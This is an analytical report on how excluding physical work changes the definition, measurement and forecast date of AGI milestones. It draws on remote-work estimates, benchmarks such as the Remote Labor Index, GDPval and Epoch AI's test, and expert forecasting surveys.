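Small changes in the question can change the count a lot. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) used GPT-4o to keep only tasks in mainly computer-based occupations that a worker could finish on a computer and that came up more than once a month. That left 2,131 of the 18,796 tasks, or 11%. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) started from the same filter but found that GPT-4o had sometimes excluded whole occupations, such as nursing and teaching, that plainly involve work AI can help with. Its final list had 10,131 tasks, or 54%. Part of the increase comes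 from dropping the once-a-month rule, but both lists are meant to answer roughly the same question.

People don't agree perfectly on the labels either. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to label whether each O\*NET task requires touching or moving objects or people, not counting typing or using a mouse. This is a simpler question than whether someone could do the task from home. Two people also labelled a random sample of 200 tasks. They agreed with the model on 183 and 184 tasks, and with each other on 181. The model did about as well as a person would, but the two people still disagreed on about one task in ten.

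### How many people work from home now

Surveys of how much people actually work from home give much smaller numbers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 22.4% of US workers did at least some of their paid work at home in 2025, and 10.5% did all of it there. Work done at home made up 15.5% of all hours worked. In March 2026, the share of workers doing at least some work at home was 22.6%.

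A separate monthly survey gives somewhat higher figures. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) found in *SWAA September 2026 Updates* that Americans worked about 26% of full paid days at home in July 2026. Over the year to August, 12% of full-time employees were fully remote, 26% split their time and 62% were always on site. The online survey covers people aged 20 to 64 who earned at least $10,000 in the previous year. The researchers acknowledge that it may include too many people comfortable with technology.

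These figures are a poor guide to what people could do from home, because employers' policies affect them strongly. In Barrero and colleagues' data, people with graduate degrees worked 59% of their full paid days at home in 2020 and 33% in 2026. The share of their work that could be done from home can't have fallen that much in six years. Only 36% of computer and mathematical workers did all their hours at home in 2025, although Dingel and Neiman classify all of those jobs as ones that can be done from home.

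How many people actually work from home does matter for one milestone, though: the "99% of current fully remote jobs" that forecasters debated in 2023. If that means jobs that people now do entirely from home, the denominator is about a tenth of US workers, not the 37% who could do so in principle.

### Newer counts made with AI in mind

Dingel and Neiman were studying lockdowns, whereas Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026), in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, built a classification to measure what AI might do. They first split O\*NET's compound tasks, turning 18,796 tasks into 23,850 smaller units. For example, O\*NET lists "Diagnose and repair heating systems" as one task, but the diagnosis is mostly reasoning and the repair is mostly handling pipes, so a single label would be wrong for one of them.

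Three language models from different companies then rated each unit separately for how much thinking and how much physical ability it takes, and how strongly rules restrict the use of AI on it. Where the models disagreed, each read the others' reasoning and rated the unit again, and the researchers used the majority rating. They weighted the results by the number of people in each occupation and an estimate of how those people divide their time.

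By this count, 48.9% of US labour time is "purely digital". Another 14.8% requires perceiving a place or moving through it, but not handling anything. The remaining 36.3% involves handling things, from repetitive motions at a fixed workstation to work that a person can't pause for five seconds without something going wrong. (The paper's text gives 31.6% for this last group, but only 36.3% makes its own table add up to 100%.)

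The purely digital share is well above Barnett's 34%. Judging by the paper's examples, one reason may be that its "purely digital" is closer to "non-physical" than to "remote". The paper counts text, voice and video as digital, and rates a maths teacher solving problems at a whiteboard as purely digital. That makes sense for judging whether AI needs a robot arm to help, but less sense for judging whether anyone does the work remotely, and it brings back Dingel and Neiman's problem with teachers.

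The McKinsey Global Institute's *Agents, robots, and us* counts all non-physical work and gets a still higher share, about 65% of US working hours. Much of the difference from the remote estimates must be non-physical work that people do face to face, such as managing, selling and teaching. Roughly a third of the non-physical hours depend on social and emotional skills.

The choice between "digital" and "cognitive" as the boundary seems to matter less than the choice between "remote" and "non-physical". *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of real work tasks, checked its measure of digital work against standard measures and found that more digital occupations score higher on non-routine thinking and lower on manual work.

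### Jobs, tasks, hours or wages

Each of these estimates also comes with a unit, and the units have their own problems.

A raw count of tasks depends on how finely the compilers of O\*NET divided each occupation. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that the database has a lot of redundancy. Programming appears as a separate task in more than 30 occupations, so a raw count includes it more than 30 times, however many programmers there are. Researchers can correct for this with weights, but the choice of weights then affects the result. Tomlinson and colleagues count a task that workers rate 5 out of 5 for importance 16 times as heavily as one rated 1, because they think the five-point scale compresses very large differences. That is a reasonable guess, but so is 4 times or 50.

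Hours are easier to interpret, because most people would agree that an AI able to do the tasks that fill half of all working hours can do half the work. But workers tell O\*NET how often they do a task, not how long it takes, so converting their answers into hours requires assuming how long each task lasts.

Counting whole jobs is the simplest approach and the most relevant to employment, though it ignores the desk work in in-person jobs. Weighting work by wages suits definitions like the OpenAI Charter's, which refers to "economically valuable work", because wages reflect what employers will pay for. But wages also change as AI spreads. If AI lowers programmers' pay, programming becomes a smaller share of total wages, so AI changes the total against which it is measured. The simplest fix is to use wages from one stated year throughout.

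### What full automation of remote work adds up to

Let *s* be the share of all work that lies inside the boundary, *c* AI's coverage of that work, and *e* the share of the outside work that AI can do. The share of all work that AI can do is then

total = s·c + (1 − s)·e

For example, the McKinsey Global Institute estimates that technology that existed in 2025, including some demonstrated only in laboratories, could in theory automate non-physical work amounting to 44% of all US work hours and physical work amounting to 13%. Non-physical work makes up 65% of hours, so *c* is 44 ÷ 65, or about 68%. Physical work makes up 35%, so *e* is 13 ÷ 35, or about 37%. The total is 0.65 × 0.68 + 0.35 × 0.37, or about 57%.

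Read loosely, those numbers put 2025 technology past "most non-physical work" and even past "most work" of any kind. Hardly anyone concluded from them that AGI had arrived, and with good reason, because the estimate adds up what many separate machines and programs could do. Some of these don't use AI, and no single system could do more than part of the total. Still, the estimate shows that "most" is a weak requirement unless a definition also says that one system has to do the work, and how well.

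Now suppose AI can do everything inside the boundary, so that *c* = 1. To reach half of all work it also needs

e = (0.5 − s) ÷ (1 − s)

With Dingel and Neiman's estimate that 37% of jobs can be done from home, the share is (0.5 − 0.37) ÷ 0.63, or about 21%. An AI that could do all of those jobs would still have to do about a fifth of the others to reach half of all jobs. The table repeats the calculation for the other estimates, and for totals of 90% and 99%.

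| Work inside the boundary | Share of all work (*s*) | Outside work needed for half of all work | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who did all their hours at home in 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | 10.5% | 44% | 89% | 99% |
| Remote tasks (Epoch AI) | 34% | 24% | 85% | 98% |
| Jobs people could do at home (Dingel and Neiman) | 37% | 21% | 84% | 98% |
| The same jobs, by wages (Dingel and Neiman) | 46% | 7% | 81% | 98% |
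| Purely digital labour time (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga) | 48.9% | 2% | 80% | 98% |
| Non-physical hours (McKinsey Global Institute) | 65% | none | 71% | 97% |

An AI that automated all remote work and nothing else would not be doing "most" work, whether measured by jobs, wages or tasks. By wages it would fall only four percentage points short of half, which is less than the uncertainty in the estimate. Dingel and Neiman's own hand scores put the remote share of wages at 42% instead of 46%, so to reach half the AI would also have to automate 14% of non-remote work instead of 7%.

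Work outside fully remote jobs needn't be physical. Nurses, site managers and police officers can't do their jobs from home, but they spend part of the week writing reports. An AI that had mastered every fully remote job could almost certainly write those too. If the share is measured by wages and hours, with credit for parts of jobs, their paperwork might supply the missing 7% without robots. Epoch AI's count already includes remote tasks from every occupation, so its missing 24% would have to come from work that must be done in person.

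It is also generous to assume that the AI can do all the work inside the boundary. If it could do only 90%, it would need to do 16% of the work outside to reach half of all wages, more than twice as much as at full coverage. Measured by jobs instead of wages, it would need to do about 27% of the outside work, and measured by tasks, about 29%.

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga add up the labour time spent on tasks that need no more than contextual judgement and that no professional standard or law keeps from AI. The purely digital ones make up 40.2% of all labour time. Adding tasks that involve seeing or moving through a place brings the total to 50.5%, and adding handling work in controlled settings such as factories brings it to 65.3%. So AI could reach half of labour time by using cameras and sensors in the physical world, without handling objects. However, the researchers asked what AI would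 need to halve the time a worker spends on a task, so these figures don't measure how much work AI could do without a person.

### "Most", 90% and 99%

The table also shows that the choice of boundary matters much more when the pass mark is half of all work than when it is 99%. At half, the share of outside work required ranges from 44% to nothing, depending on the boundary. At 99%, it is at least 97% in every row, so that mark can't be met without robots that do almost everything people do with their hands.

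Most restricted definitions apply the pass mark only to the work inside the boundary, which makes them harder to compare. "Most non-physical tasks", as in the Google DeepMind levels, comes to about a third of US working hours on the McKinsey Global Institute's figures. "99% of current fully remote jobs" comes to about a tenth of US workers. The second definition has a much higher pass mark but covers far less work. Whether it is harder to meet depends on how hard the last few per cent of those jobs turn out to be.

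The last few points of coverage are likely to take a long time. Suppose that coverage follows an S-shaped curve, as the spread of many technologies has, so that the ratio of work AI can do to work it can't do doubles every year. The ratio is 1 at 50% coverage, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. Getting from 50% to 90% then takes a little over three years, and getting from 90% to 99% takes about three and a half. The doubling time is made up, but changing it would lengthen or shorten both periods by the same proportion.

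Nobody has shown that coverage of real work follows this curve, and actual progress could be faster or slower. A new general ability might let AI do most of the remaining tasks at once, or those tasks might take longer because they depend on rare situations, undocumented knowledge, or trust. Either way, two people who agree about AI's rate of progress can give dates several years apart because one means 90% coverage and the other means 99%.

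Law may prevent AI from automating some of the last few per cent of work. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga estimate that 8% of US labour time goes on tasks where a statute limits the use of AI, even when it only assists a licensed professional. Some of these tasks are entirely desk work, such as signing off a company's accounts or making legal determinations. They estimate that another 0.1% goes on tasks that require a human by definition, such as giving sworn testimony. These limits matter only if a definition counts the work AI has automated rather than the work it could do. In that case, AI may not reach a 99% pass mark until legislatures change the law. The two researchers expect that kind of change to take 5 to 15 years.

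High pass marks are also sensitive to uncertainty in the labels. Tomlinson and colleagues' two annotators disagreed on whether 19 of 200 tasks were physical. A 99% pass mark lets AI fail one task in a hundred, but nearly ten in a hundred may or may not belong on the list. Anyone could then declare the milestone reached or missed by relabelling a few tasks. The only real defence is to publish the list of tasks, with their weights, before testing begins and then leave it unchanged. At a pass mark of "most", the same uncertainty matters only when coverage is close to half.

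Tomlinson and colleagues show how much a cut-off can matter. They looked at which work activities people use Microsoft's Copilot chatbot for and asked what share of the workforce has at least half of its work among them. The share was close to zero if an activity had to make up at least 1% of the chatbot's use to count, and close to 100% if it had to make up only 0.01%. They decided that these absolute numbers weren't reliable and reported only how occupations compare with each other. An AGI milestone has to be an absolute number, so someone setting one can't do the same, but the example is a good reason to try several cut-offs before settling on one.

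### When one task fails the whole job

A pass mark for jobs is much stricter than the same pass mark for tasks. If AI can do nine of a job's ten equally important tasks, the job scores 90% on a test that counts tasks but zero on one that counts whole jobs, because the employer still needs someone for the tenth. If that task is a weekly visit to a building site, better software won't enable AI to do it.

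An AI that can do most tasks may still be unable to do most whole jobs. O\*NET lists an average of about 20 tasks per occupation. If AI can do 90% of all tasks, and the ones it can't do are spread randomly across occupations, the chance that it can do all 20 tasks in a given occupation is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If it can do 99% of tasks, the chance is about 82%. To do 90% of whole jobs, it would need to do about 99.5% of tasks.

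In practice, AI's failures will cluster in certain jobs, as remote tasks do, rather than fall at random, and this raises the share of whole jobs AI can do. In the most favourable case, all the failures fall in one-tenth of the jobs, so an AI that can do 90% of tasks can do 90% of jobs. In the least favourable case, every job includes two tasks that AI can't do, so the same AI can't do any whole job. "AI can do 90% of the work" could describe either case, so a milestone has to be defined in terms of either tasks or jobs.

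Under Barnett's top-five test, a single in-person task also excludes an occupation from the remote category, even if its other four main tasks are remote. Dingel and Neiman made a related point when they compared their figures with earlier surveys. They noted that, in a lockdown, being able to do most of a job at home is importantly different from being able to do all of it.

The difference matters to employers and workers too. In May 2026 Amodei said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Agglomerations' *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay by an economist at the University of Toronto, explains how this could happen. A lawyer who no longer spends hours on routine documents has more time for clients and strategy. The service gets better and cheaper, people may buy more of it, and the remaining 10% of the work can grow to fill the lawyer's day.

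On that view, an AI could pass a 90% task test while nearly every lawyer stayed employed. To pass a whole-job test, it would also have to learn the work lawyers had moved into, which by then would be most of their job. A milestone based on a fixed task list would miss this shift because the list would still give the routine documents their old weight.

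## Testing whether AI can do the work that counts

Even with a fixed list of tasks, nobody can test an AI on all the remote work in an economy, so testers take a sample and assume the rest is similar. The main samples so far are paid freelance projects, tasks that professionals wrote about their own occupations, and the everyday work of one research group. Leading models' results on these samples ranged from zero to 83% in 2026, so a score means little unless we know which sample it came from and what counted as a pass.

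### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI, built the Remote Labor Index mostly from work that clients had already paid for. Scale AI chose freelance work because each project has a clear brief, price and finished product.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* benchmark from freelancers' past work. They advertised on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and paid an average of $41 for samples. The 358 people they hired supplied 550 projects, of which 240 remained after filtering, spread over 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Others wanted furniture layouts for a flat, a browser game, or a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The original work took more than 6,000 hours and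 cost about $144,000. Half the projects took 11.5 hours or less and cost $200 or less, but the largest took 450 hours and cost $22,500.

An AI agent gets the brief and the client's files, with an instruction not to ask questions, and returns finished files. Three people compare its work with what the freelancer delivered. Each decides whether a "reasonable client" would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work, and the majority decides the result. Judges have to overlook any minor flaw in the AI's version that the freelancer's version shares. The share of projects accepted is the automation rate. The researchers had first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish.

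The judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of their accuracy because nearly every submission failed, and judges who reject everything agree perfectly. Two of the researchers provided better evidence by rechecking 50 randomly chosen comparisons, where they found no good AI work that judges had wrongly rejected. With a sample that small, the error rate could still have been as high as 5.8%. Missed successes at that rate would have raised the best score from 2.5% to about 8%.

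### What the freelance sample leaves out

Mazeika and colleagues wanted projects that one person could finish alone and a judge could assess on the spot. So they excluded work that requires a team or dealing with clients, open-ended contracts, and anything whose results take months to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. That removed all customer service, technical support, project management, recruiting and coaching. They also dropped most legal work, because of private data, and desktop software, because judges couldn't open it in a browser.

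They also dropped content writing and related categories, for the opposite reason. AI could already do many of those projects, so including them "would not provide much information". This makes sense for a benchmark meant to track progress, but it lowers the score if it is read as an estimate of how much remote work AI can do. Leaving out clients and colleagues probably raises the score. Nobody has measured whether the two effects roughly cancel out.

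The index therefore includes no call-centre work, although a call-centre agent's job counts under every boundary compared earlier. It includes some programming, mainly for web pages, games and data projects.

Mazeika and colleagues say their mix of projects is much closer to real freelance work than earlier benchmarks. They support this by comparing it with Upwork's list of categories, so a category with a few jobs counts as much as one with thousands. They note that software would have a larger share if actual jobs were counted.

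### From 2.5% to 41.3%

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Judges found that 46% of the AI submissions were of poor quality and 36% were incomplete. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. The successes were mostly sound editing, logos, advertisements, written reports and simple interactive charts.

The organisers' July 2026 update, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, gives scores of 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for its Claude Fable 5. Other reports put Fable 5 at 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the evaluators had tested it on only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. Success on 35 of 218 projects gives 16.1%, and 38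 of 240 gives 15.8%, so the lower score presumably comes from the completed run. The official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, also lists 15.8%.

Both numbers are now out of date. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. In Anthropic's published comparisons, the new model scores 41.3%, against about 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra, according to *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026). Fable 5.2's score is 99 of 240 projects. With a sample this size, chance could move a score near 40% by about six points either way. The half-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Astra is a single project, which isn't a meaningful difference, but the rise from 15.8% to 41.3% is far too large to be chance.

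Part of the rise since 2025 comes from better test conditions. In the first round, no agent spent more than $30 on a project, and the average was $2.34. By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticised each draft until it approved the work or the money ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. These generous conditions are appropriate for testing what AI can do. But if the milestone requires AI to be cheaper than people, as FutureSearch's does, the budget matters, because half of these projects cost $200 or less when people did them.

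The score also gives a $50 logo the same weight as a $5,000 animation. Manus finished 2.5% of the projects in the first round, but freelancers had earned only $1,720 for those projects, or 1.2% of the $143,991 paid for the whole set. The early successes were concentrated in the cheap projects, so a claim that Manus could do 2.5% of remote work would have been about twice too high by pay, even for this small market.

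Judging all this by hand is slow, so the organisers tried to replace the human judges with an AI. They tuned it until it matched human verdicts on older models, then tested it on newer ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people had passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people had passed 8.3%, though it still put the models in nearly the right order. GPT-5.5's bathroom design is an example of work that could fool it. GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make a good-looking picture, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice, and using such software is one of the things AI agents are worst at. An AI-graded score may therefore be good enough to show which model is ahead, but not to show that a model has reached a milestone's pass mark.

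### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval, mentioned earlier for its measure of digital work, starts from occupations instead of projects. It covers the nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it includes the mostly digital occupations with the highest total earnings.

They had a language model label every O\*NET task in an occupation as digital or not, then weighted the tasks by how relevant, frequent and important workers say they are. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the weighted total, which left 44 occupations. These include software developers, lawyers and accountants, as well as registered nurses, concierges and the supervisors of police officers.

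Workers in those 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, roughly a quarter of all US wages. That total includes all of a nurse's pay, but GDPval tests only the part of the job that ends in a document or other file. If every occupation exactly met the 60% threshold, and pay followed the task weights, the digital part would be worth $1.8 trillion. The real amount is higher, but below $3 trillion, since many of the occupations are almost entirely digital.

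Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks from their own work, 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI published 220 of them. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the professional's own finished product, such as a legal brief, a slide deck or a care plan. A task takes a person about seven hours on average. Other people from the same occupation then compare the human's and the AI's versions without knowing which is which, and judge whether one is better or they are equally good.

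GDPval's main result is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. When the test came out in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored just under 48%. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Since then, some reports have used GDPval-AA, a separate test built on the same material, which ranks models by Elo, the rating system used in chess. By mid-2026 Claude Opus 5 had 1,861 points on the second version of GDPval-AA, over 100 more than Claude Fable 5, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*. A model with a 100-point lead wins nearly two in three comparisons against the other model. Elo scores rank models against each other but don't measure how much of anyone's job they could do.

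### Why GDPval scores run so much higher

GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of its GDPval comparisons but completed only 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index projects at its best setting. Both tests compare AI with experienced professionals, so a difference in human standards can't explain much of the gap.

Most of the difference between results on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index probably comes from the kind of work they test. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes it to the content and context of the tasks. GDPval is heavy on writing, research and administrative tasks, which Mazeika and colleagues say are shared across many professions and which language models handle best. The Remote Labor Index deliberately leaves out most writing and includes a lot of video, 3D modelling, architecture and sound, where an agent must run specialist software and look or listen to tell whether the result is good. In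 July 2026, models were still failing at playtesting a real-time game and at transcribing music.

The size of the work also matters. An average GDPval task takes a person seven hours. An average freelance project takes nearly 29 and often includes several files that have to match, so one bad file can make the whole project fail. But length alone doesn't seem to be why the models fail. When the organisers grouped the freelance projects by how long they had taken a person, the models' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer.

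The two benchmarks also judge work by different standards. GDPval graders pick the better of two documents, which may still not be good enough to use, while the Remote Labor Index requires work that a client would accept. GDPval requests also include context that is rarely written down in an ordinary job. When OpenAI's researchers removed some of it, the model they tested did worse.

Human professionals would not score 100% on either test. If graders compared two equally good professionals on GDPval, each would win about half the comparisons, plus a share of the ties. So a model at 50% is roughly as good as the professionals, and a score of 83% means that graders preferred the AI's version or saw no difference in 83% of comparisons, not that AI can do 83% of the work. On the Remote Labor Index, a second freelancer working from the same briefs would surely fail some of them. A pass mark of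 99% on either test would therefore hold AI to a higher standard than the people it is supposed to replace.

### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

Researchers at Epoch AI tested AI on their own work, which gave them an unusual advantage because they know exactly what it requires. In February 2026 one of them, Anson Ho, tried to hand his job over to AI, which failed every task. He expected that to change before the end of the decade. Epoch AI then built a larger test from its regular work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to find the relevant context themselves, and Epoch AI held them to the standard it expects of people.

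In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that, among newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two are about level on Epoch AI's index of standard benchmarks. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

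The average can be 82% while the pass rate is zero because the average gives partial credit. A research article can have correct data and tidy charts but still miss the most interesting finding, which is roughly what happened. Models struggled to pick out the key results, tended to reuse existing ideas and settled for their first attempt. They also rated their own output above better work by people, and the Remote Labor Index had found the same optimism in its agents.

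In this report's terms, coverage of Epoch AI's work at the employee standard was zero. For one employer, that result is about as trustworthy as it can be, because the graders were the people who would have had to use the work. But eleven tasks from a small research group are little evidence about remote work in general, including insurance claims and payroll, where there is less to discover and a routine answer is often the right one.

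### Multiplying 16% by 46%

Multiplying one of these scores by an estimate from the previous section can be misleading. Jobs that people could do from home earn 46% of US wages by Dingel and Neiman's estimate, and Fable 5 could do about 16% of freelance projects. Multiplying the two would suggest that AI could earn about 7% of US wages, or 19% using Fable 5.2's score of 41.3%.

The arithmetic is correct, but the answer is unreliable because it assumes that AI would succeed as often on all remote work as on freelance projects. As an example with made-up numbers, suppose employers spend $100 on remote work, divided as in the table, and AI succeeds on 16% of design, video and 3D work. The other success rates are guesses, one set optimistic and one pessimistic.

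| Kind of remote work | Pay | AI's success, optimistic | AI's success, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, video and 3D | $10 | 16% | 16% |
| Software | $30 | 60% | 20% |
| Customer service and administration | $30 | 50% | 10% |
| Managing, selling and advising | $30 | 10% | 0% |
| Pay for work AI could do | | $37.60 | $10.60 |

AI could do 37.6% of the remote work in one case and 10.6% in the other. That is about 17% or 5% of all US wages. A score from design-heavy freelance work is compatible with both cases, because it doesn't measure whether AI can do the work behind the other $90.

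Freelance projects are a poor test of the 46%, which covers whole occupations, including nearly all teachers, because no freelance project resembles a day of teaching. The word "earn" is also wrong. If a client pays a freelancer $200 for a job that an AI can do for $20, the AI has taken over $200 worth of human work, but the client may now pay only $20 for it. Mazeika and colleagues track this separately as "autoflation", the fall in the cost of buying all 240 projects when each goes to the cheapest supplier able to complete it.

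Freelance pay is also a poor guide to US pay. The freelancers Mazeika and colleagues hired had earned an average of $23,364 on Upwork over 2,341 hours, or about $10 an hour. Few US office workers would accept that rate, so the prices presumably reflect a worldwide market. A sample that matched the US remote wage bill would contain far more work by managers, accountants and software engineers, with each piece weighted by what employers pay for it.

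GDPval comes closer, since its researchers chose occupations by total wages. But it has 30 tasks for every occupation regardless of total wages, so a plain average gives concierges as much weight as software developers. To get a share of wages, a judge would have to reweight the results by occupation and find some way to include remote work in the occupations GDPval left out. Epoch AI also reviews other groups' benchmarks, and its verdict on the freelance test, the *Remote Labor Index*, is "Not enough info".

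### Clients, colleagues and months-long projects

METR's definition of AGI includes months-long projects, and much of the pay in remote work goes to people who deal with clients or coordinate with colleagues. Existing tests barely cover long projects or work with other people. The freelance projects exclude both by design, and GDPval tasks are single requests with no chance to ask questions. Epoch AI's test is a partial exception because the models had to gather their own context, and no model reached the employee standard on it.

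The longest freelance project took 450 hours, or about 11 weeks of full-time work. But the agent starts with a brief that somebody has already checked for completeness. On a real project of that length, the client may change their mind partway through, or a colleague may have a file that nobody mentioned. A high score on the index would show that AI can carry out long, well-specified work, but people would still be needed to turn vague requests into specifications.

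To test the rest, someone would have to put an AI in a remote role at a real firm for several months, then ask the manager whether they would keep it. That would be slow, expensive and difficult to repeat. But a milestone that counts whole remote jobs, like the one in the 2023 debate, is a claim about how AI would perform in such a role, and scores on finished files can support that claim only indirectly.

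### Typical worker or expert

The human standard differs between tests, which the headline numbers don't show. The freelancers in the index had done an average of 89 previous jobs on Upwork. GDPval's professionals had 14 years' experience on average. Epoch AI used the standard it sets for its own employees and, for some of the work, also a lower one for outside contractors. Two Claude models' analysis of a data centre met the contractor standard but not the employee one.

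Definitions of AGI also differ in which people they compare AI with. An AI that loses to a professional with 14 years of experience might still beat the median person in that occupation, so these tests are probably too hard for Google DeepMind's "Competent AGI", which requires only median performance, and about right for METR's expert level. FutureSearch's definition requires AI to beat people but doesn't specify which ones.

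The choice of human baseline can decide whether an AI passes. Suppose a firm has ten bookkeepers and an AI that does the work better than six of them. The AI passes if it has to match the median bookkeeper but fails if it has to match the best one. An employer deciding whom to replace would probably compare the AI with the person they would hire, who is seldom the best in the field and may cost much more than the AI.

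## Forecasting the date with and without physical work

Excluding physical work from a definition of AGI can only bring the milestone forward or leave its date unchanged, because the AI has less to do. The size of the difference is harder to estimate, because forecasters rarely date the same milestone both with and without physical work, and the pairs of dates people quote usually refer to milestones that differ in other ways too.

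### The survey gap between tasks and occupations

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known pair of forecasts, from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, and a 50% chance of the same for every occupation by 2116. The 2047 forecast includes physical tasks, though a reader could easily take it as the date for cognitive work alone and 2116 as the date for physical work.

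But both questions include physical work, since "every task" covers laying bricks and "all occupations" covers bricklayers. The two dates are 69 years apart, even though a machine that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Answers to the same questions were 77 years apart in 2016 and 104 years apart in 2022.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the occupation and task questions produced different dates. People answered the occupation question after thinking about four specific jobs and naming one they expected to be among the last to go, which may have brought obstacles to mind. Only the task question told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some may have pictured handling objects when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Others may have forecast when AI would be adopted, although both questions told them to think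 about feasibility instead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, makes this mistake when it describes the 2116 date as requiring economic deployment.

Physical work may explain some of the 69 years, but how much is unknown. Wording alone has large effects in this survey. Half the respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines doing every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed future years, and their combined answers put the 50% chance 34 years away.

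Questions about single jobs should allow a better comparison, because only the job changes from one question to the next. Grace and colleagues asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. But only the AI researcher can work entirely at a computer, and one desk job is a small sample, especially when the respondents hold that job.

The survey's questions about 39 single tasks are more useful. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year of choosing to. Respondents expected wiring a new house to become feasible in 17 years, but expected several mental tasks to take longer: 19 years for researching and writing a good machine-learning paper, 22 for producing theorems worth publishing in a top mathematics journal, and 27 for solving a famous open problem in mathematics. By these estimates, a definition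 of AGI that dropped house wiring but kept mathematics would not be met any sooner. When naming an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, respondents most often chose computer and mathematical jobs, followed by jobs in science.

The survey's forecast for famous open problems was badly wrong, as AI solved some of them about three years later. Robots in 2026, meanwhile, are still learning to make beds. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 evidently didn't expect physical work to be the slow part, so their answers are a poor guide to how much sooner AGI would arrive under a definition that excludes it.

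The 2026 review still calls it the most recent large-scale expert survey. According to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026), another team surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public between October 2025 and February 2026, but the questions were about AI's effects on the economy.

### Changing only the boundary

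Let *C* be the year in which AI can do the cognitive work to the required standard, and *P* the year in which it can do the physical work. A milestone that covers both arrives in whichever year is later, so the exclusion removes

years removed = max(*C*, *P*) − *C*

If physical work takes longer, that is *P* − *C*. If cognitive work takes longer, it is zero.

To isolate the effect of physical work on the forecast date, one person has to give both dates on the same day, with the same pass mark, the same standard of quality and cost, and the same choice of whether to count work that could be automated or only work that has been. If any of these also changes, the difference between the dates will include the effect of that change.

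Excluding physical work can bring a forecaster's median date for AGI forward even if the forecaster thinks physical work is no harder for AI to master than cognitive work. Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance that AI will master cognitive work by 2035, and a 50% chance that it will master physical work by then. If the two are independent, the chance of both by 2035 is only 25%, so the median for the combined milestone is later than 2035. If one breakthrough would deliver both, the chance of both stays at 50%, and excluding physical work doesn't change the median.

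### Metaculus's two questions

Comparing two questions on the forecasting website Metaculus comes closer to this design. The first is when somebody will announce a "weakly general" AI system, and the second is when somebody will announce a "general" one, which must have robotic skill. In the second half of 2026 the median forecasts were 3 September 2027 and 8 November 2030, a little over three years apart.

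The general question requires an AI, given suitable robotic hardware and readable instructions, to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, lists the other requirements. The system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges can send images and audio and try hard to identify it as an AI. It must solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first try. It must also average 90% on exam-style questions from many subjects, with at least 75% in each. Metaculus had dropped the 75% minimum by February 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*.

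The weakly general question requires a system to pass a text-only Turing test, solve puzzles about what pronouns refer to, score well on a school mathematics exam, and learn an old Atari game. The two questions therefore differ in much more than the robot task. If a robot could build the car in 2028 but no system passed the harder conversation test until 2030, removing the car task would not make the date any earlier.

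The comparison may also understate the effect of physical work, because building one model car is only a tiny part of such work and a single demonstration is enough. A robot that failed nine times and then succeeded would meet the requirement, but it would be too unreliable for a job such as roofing.

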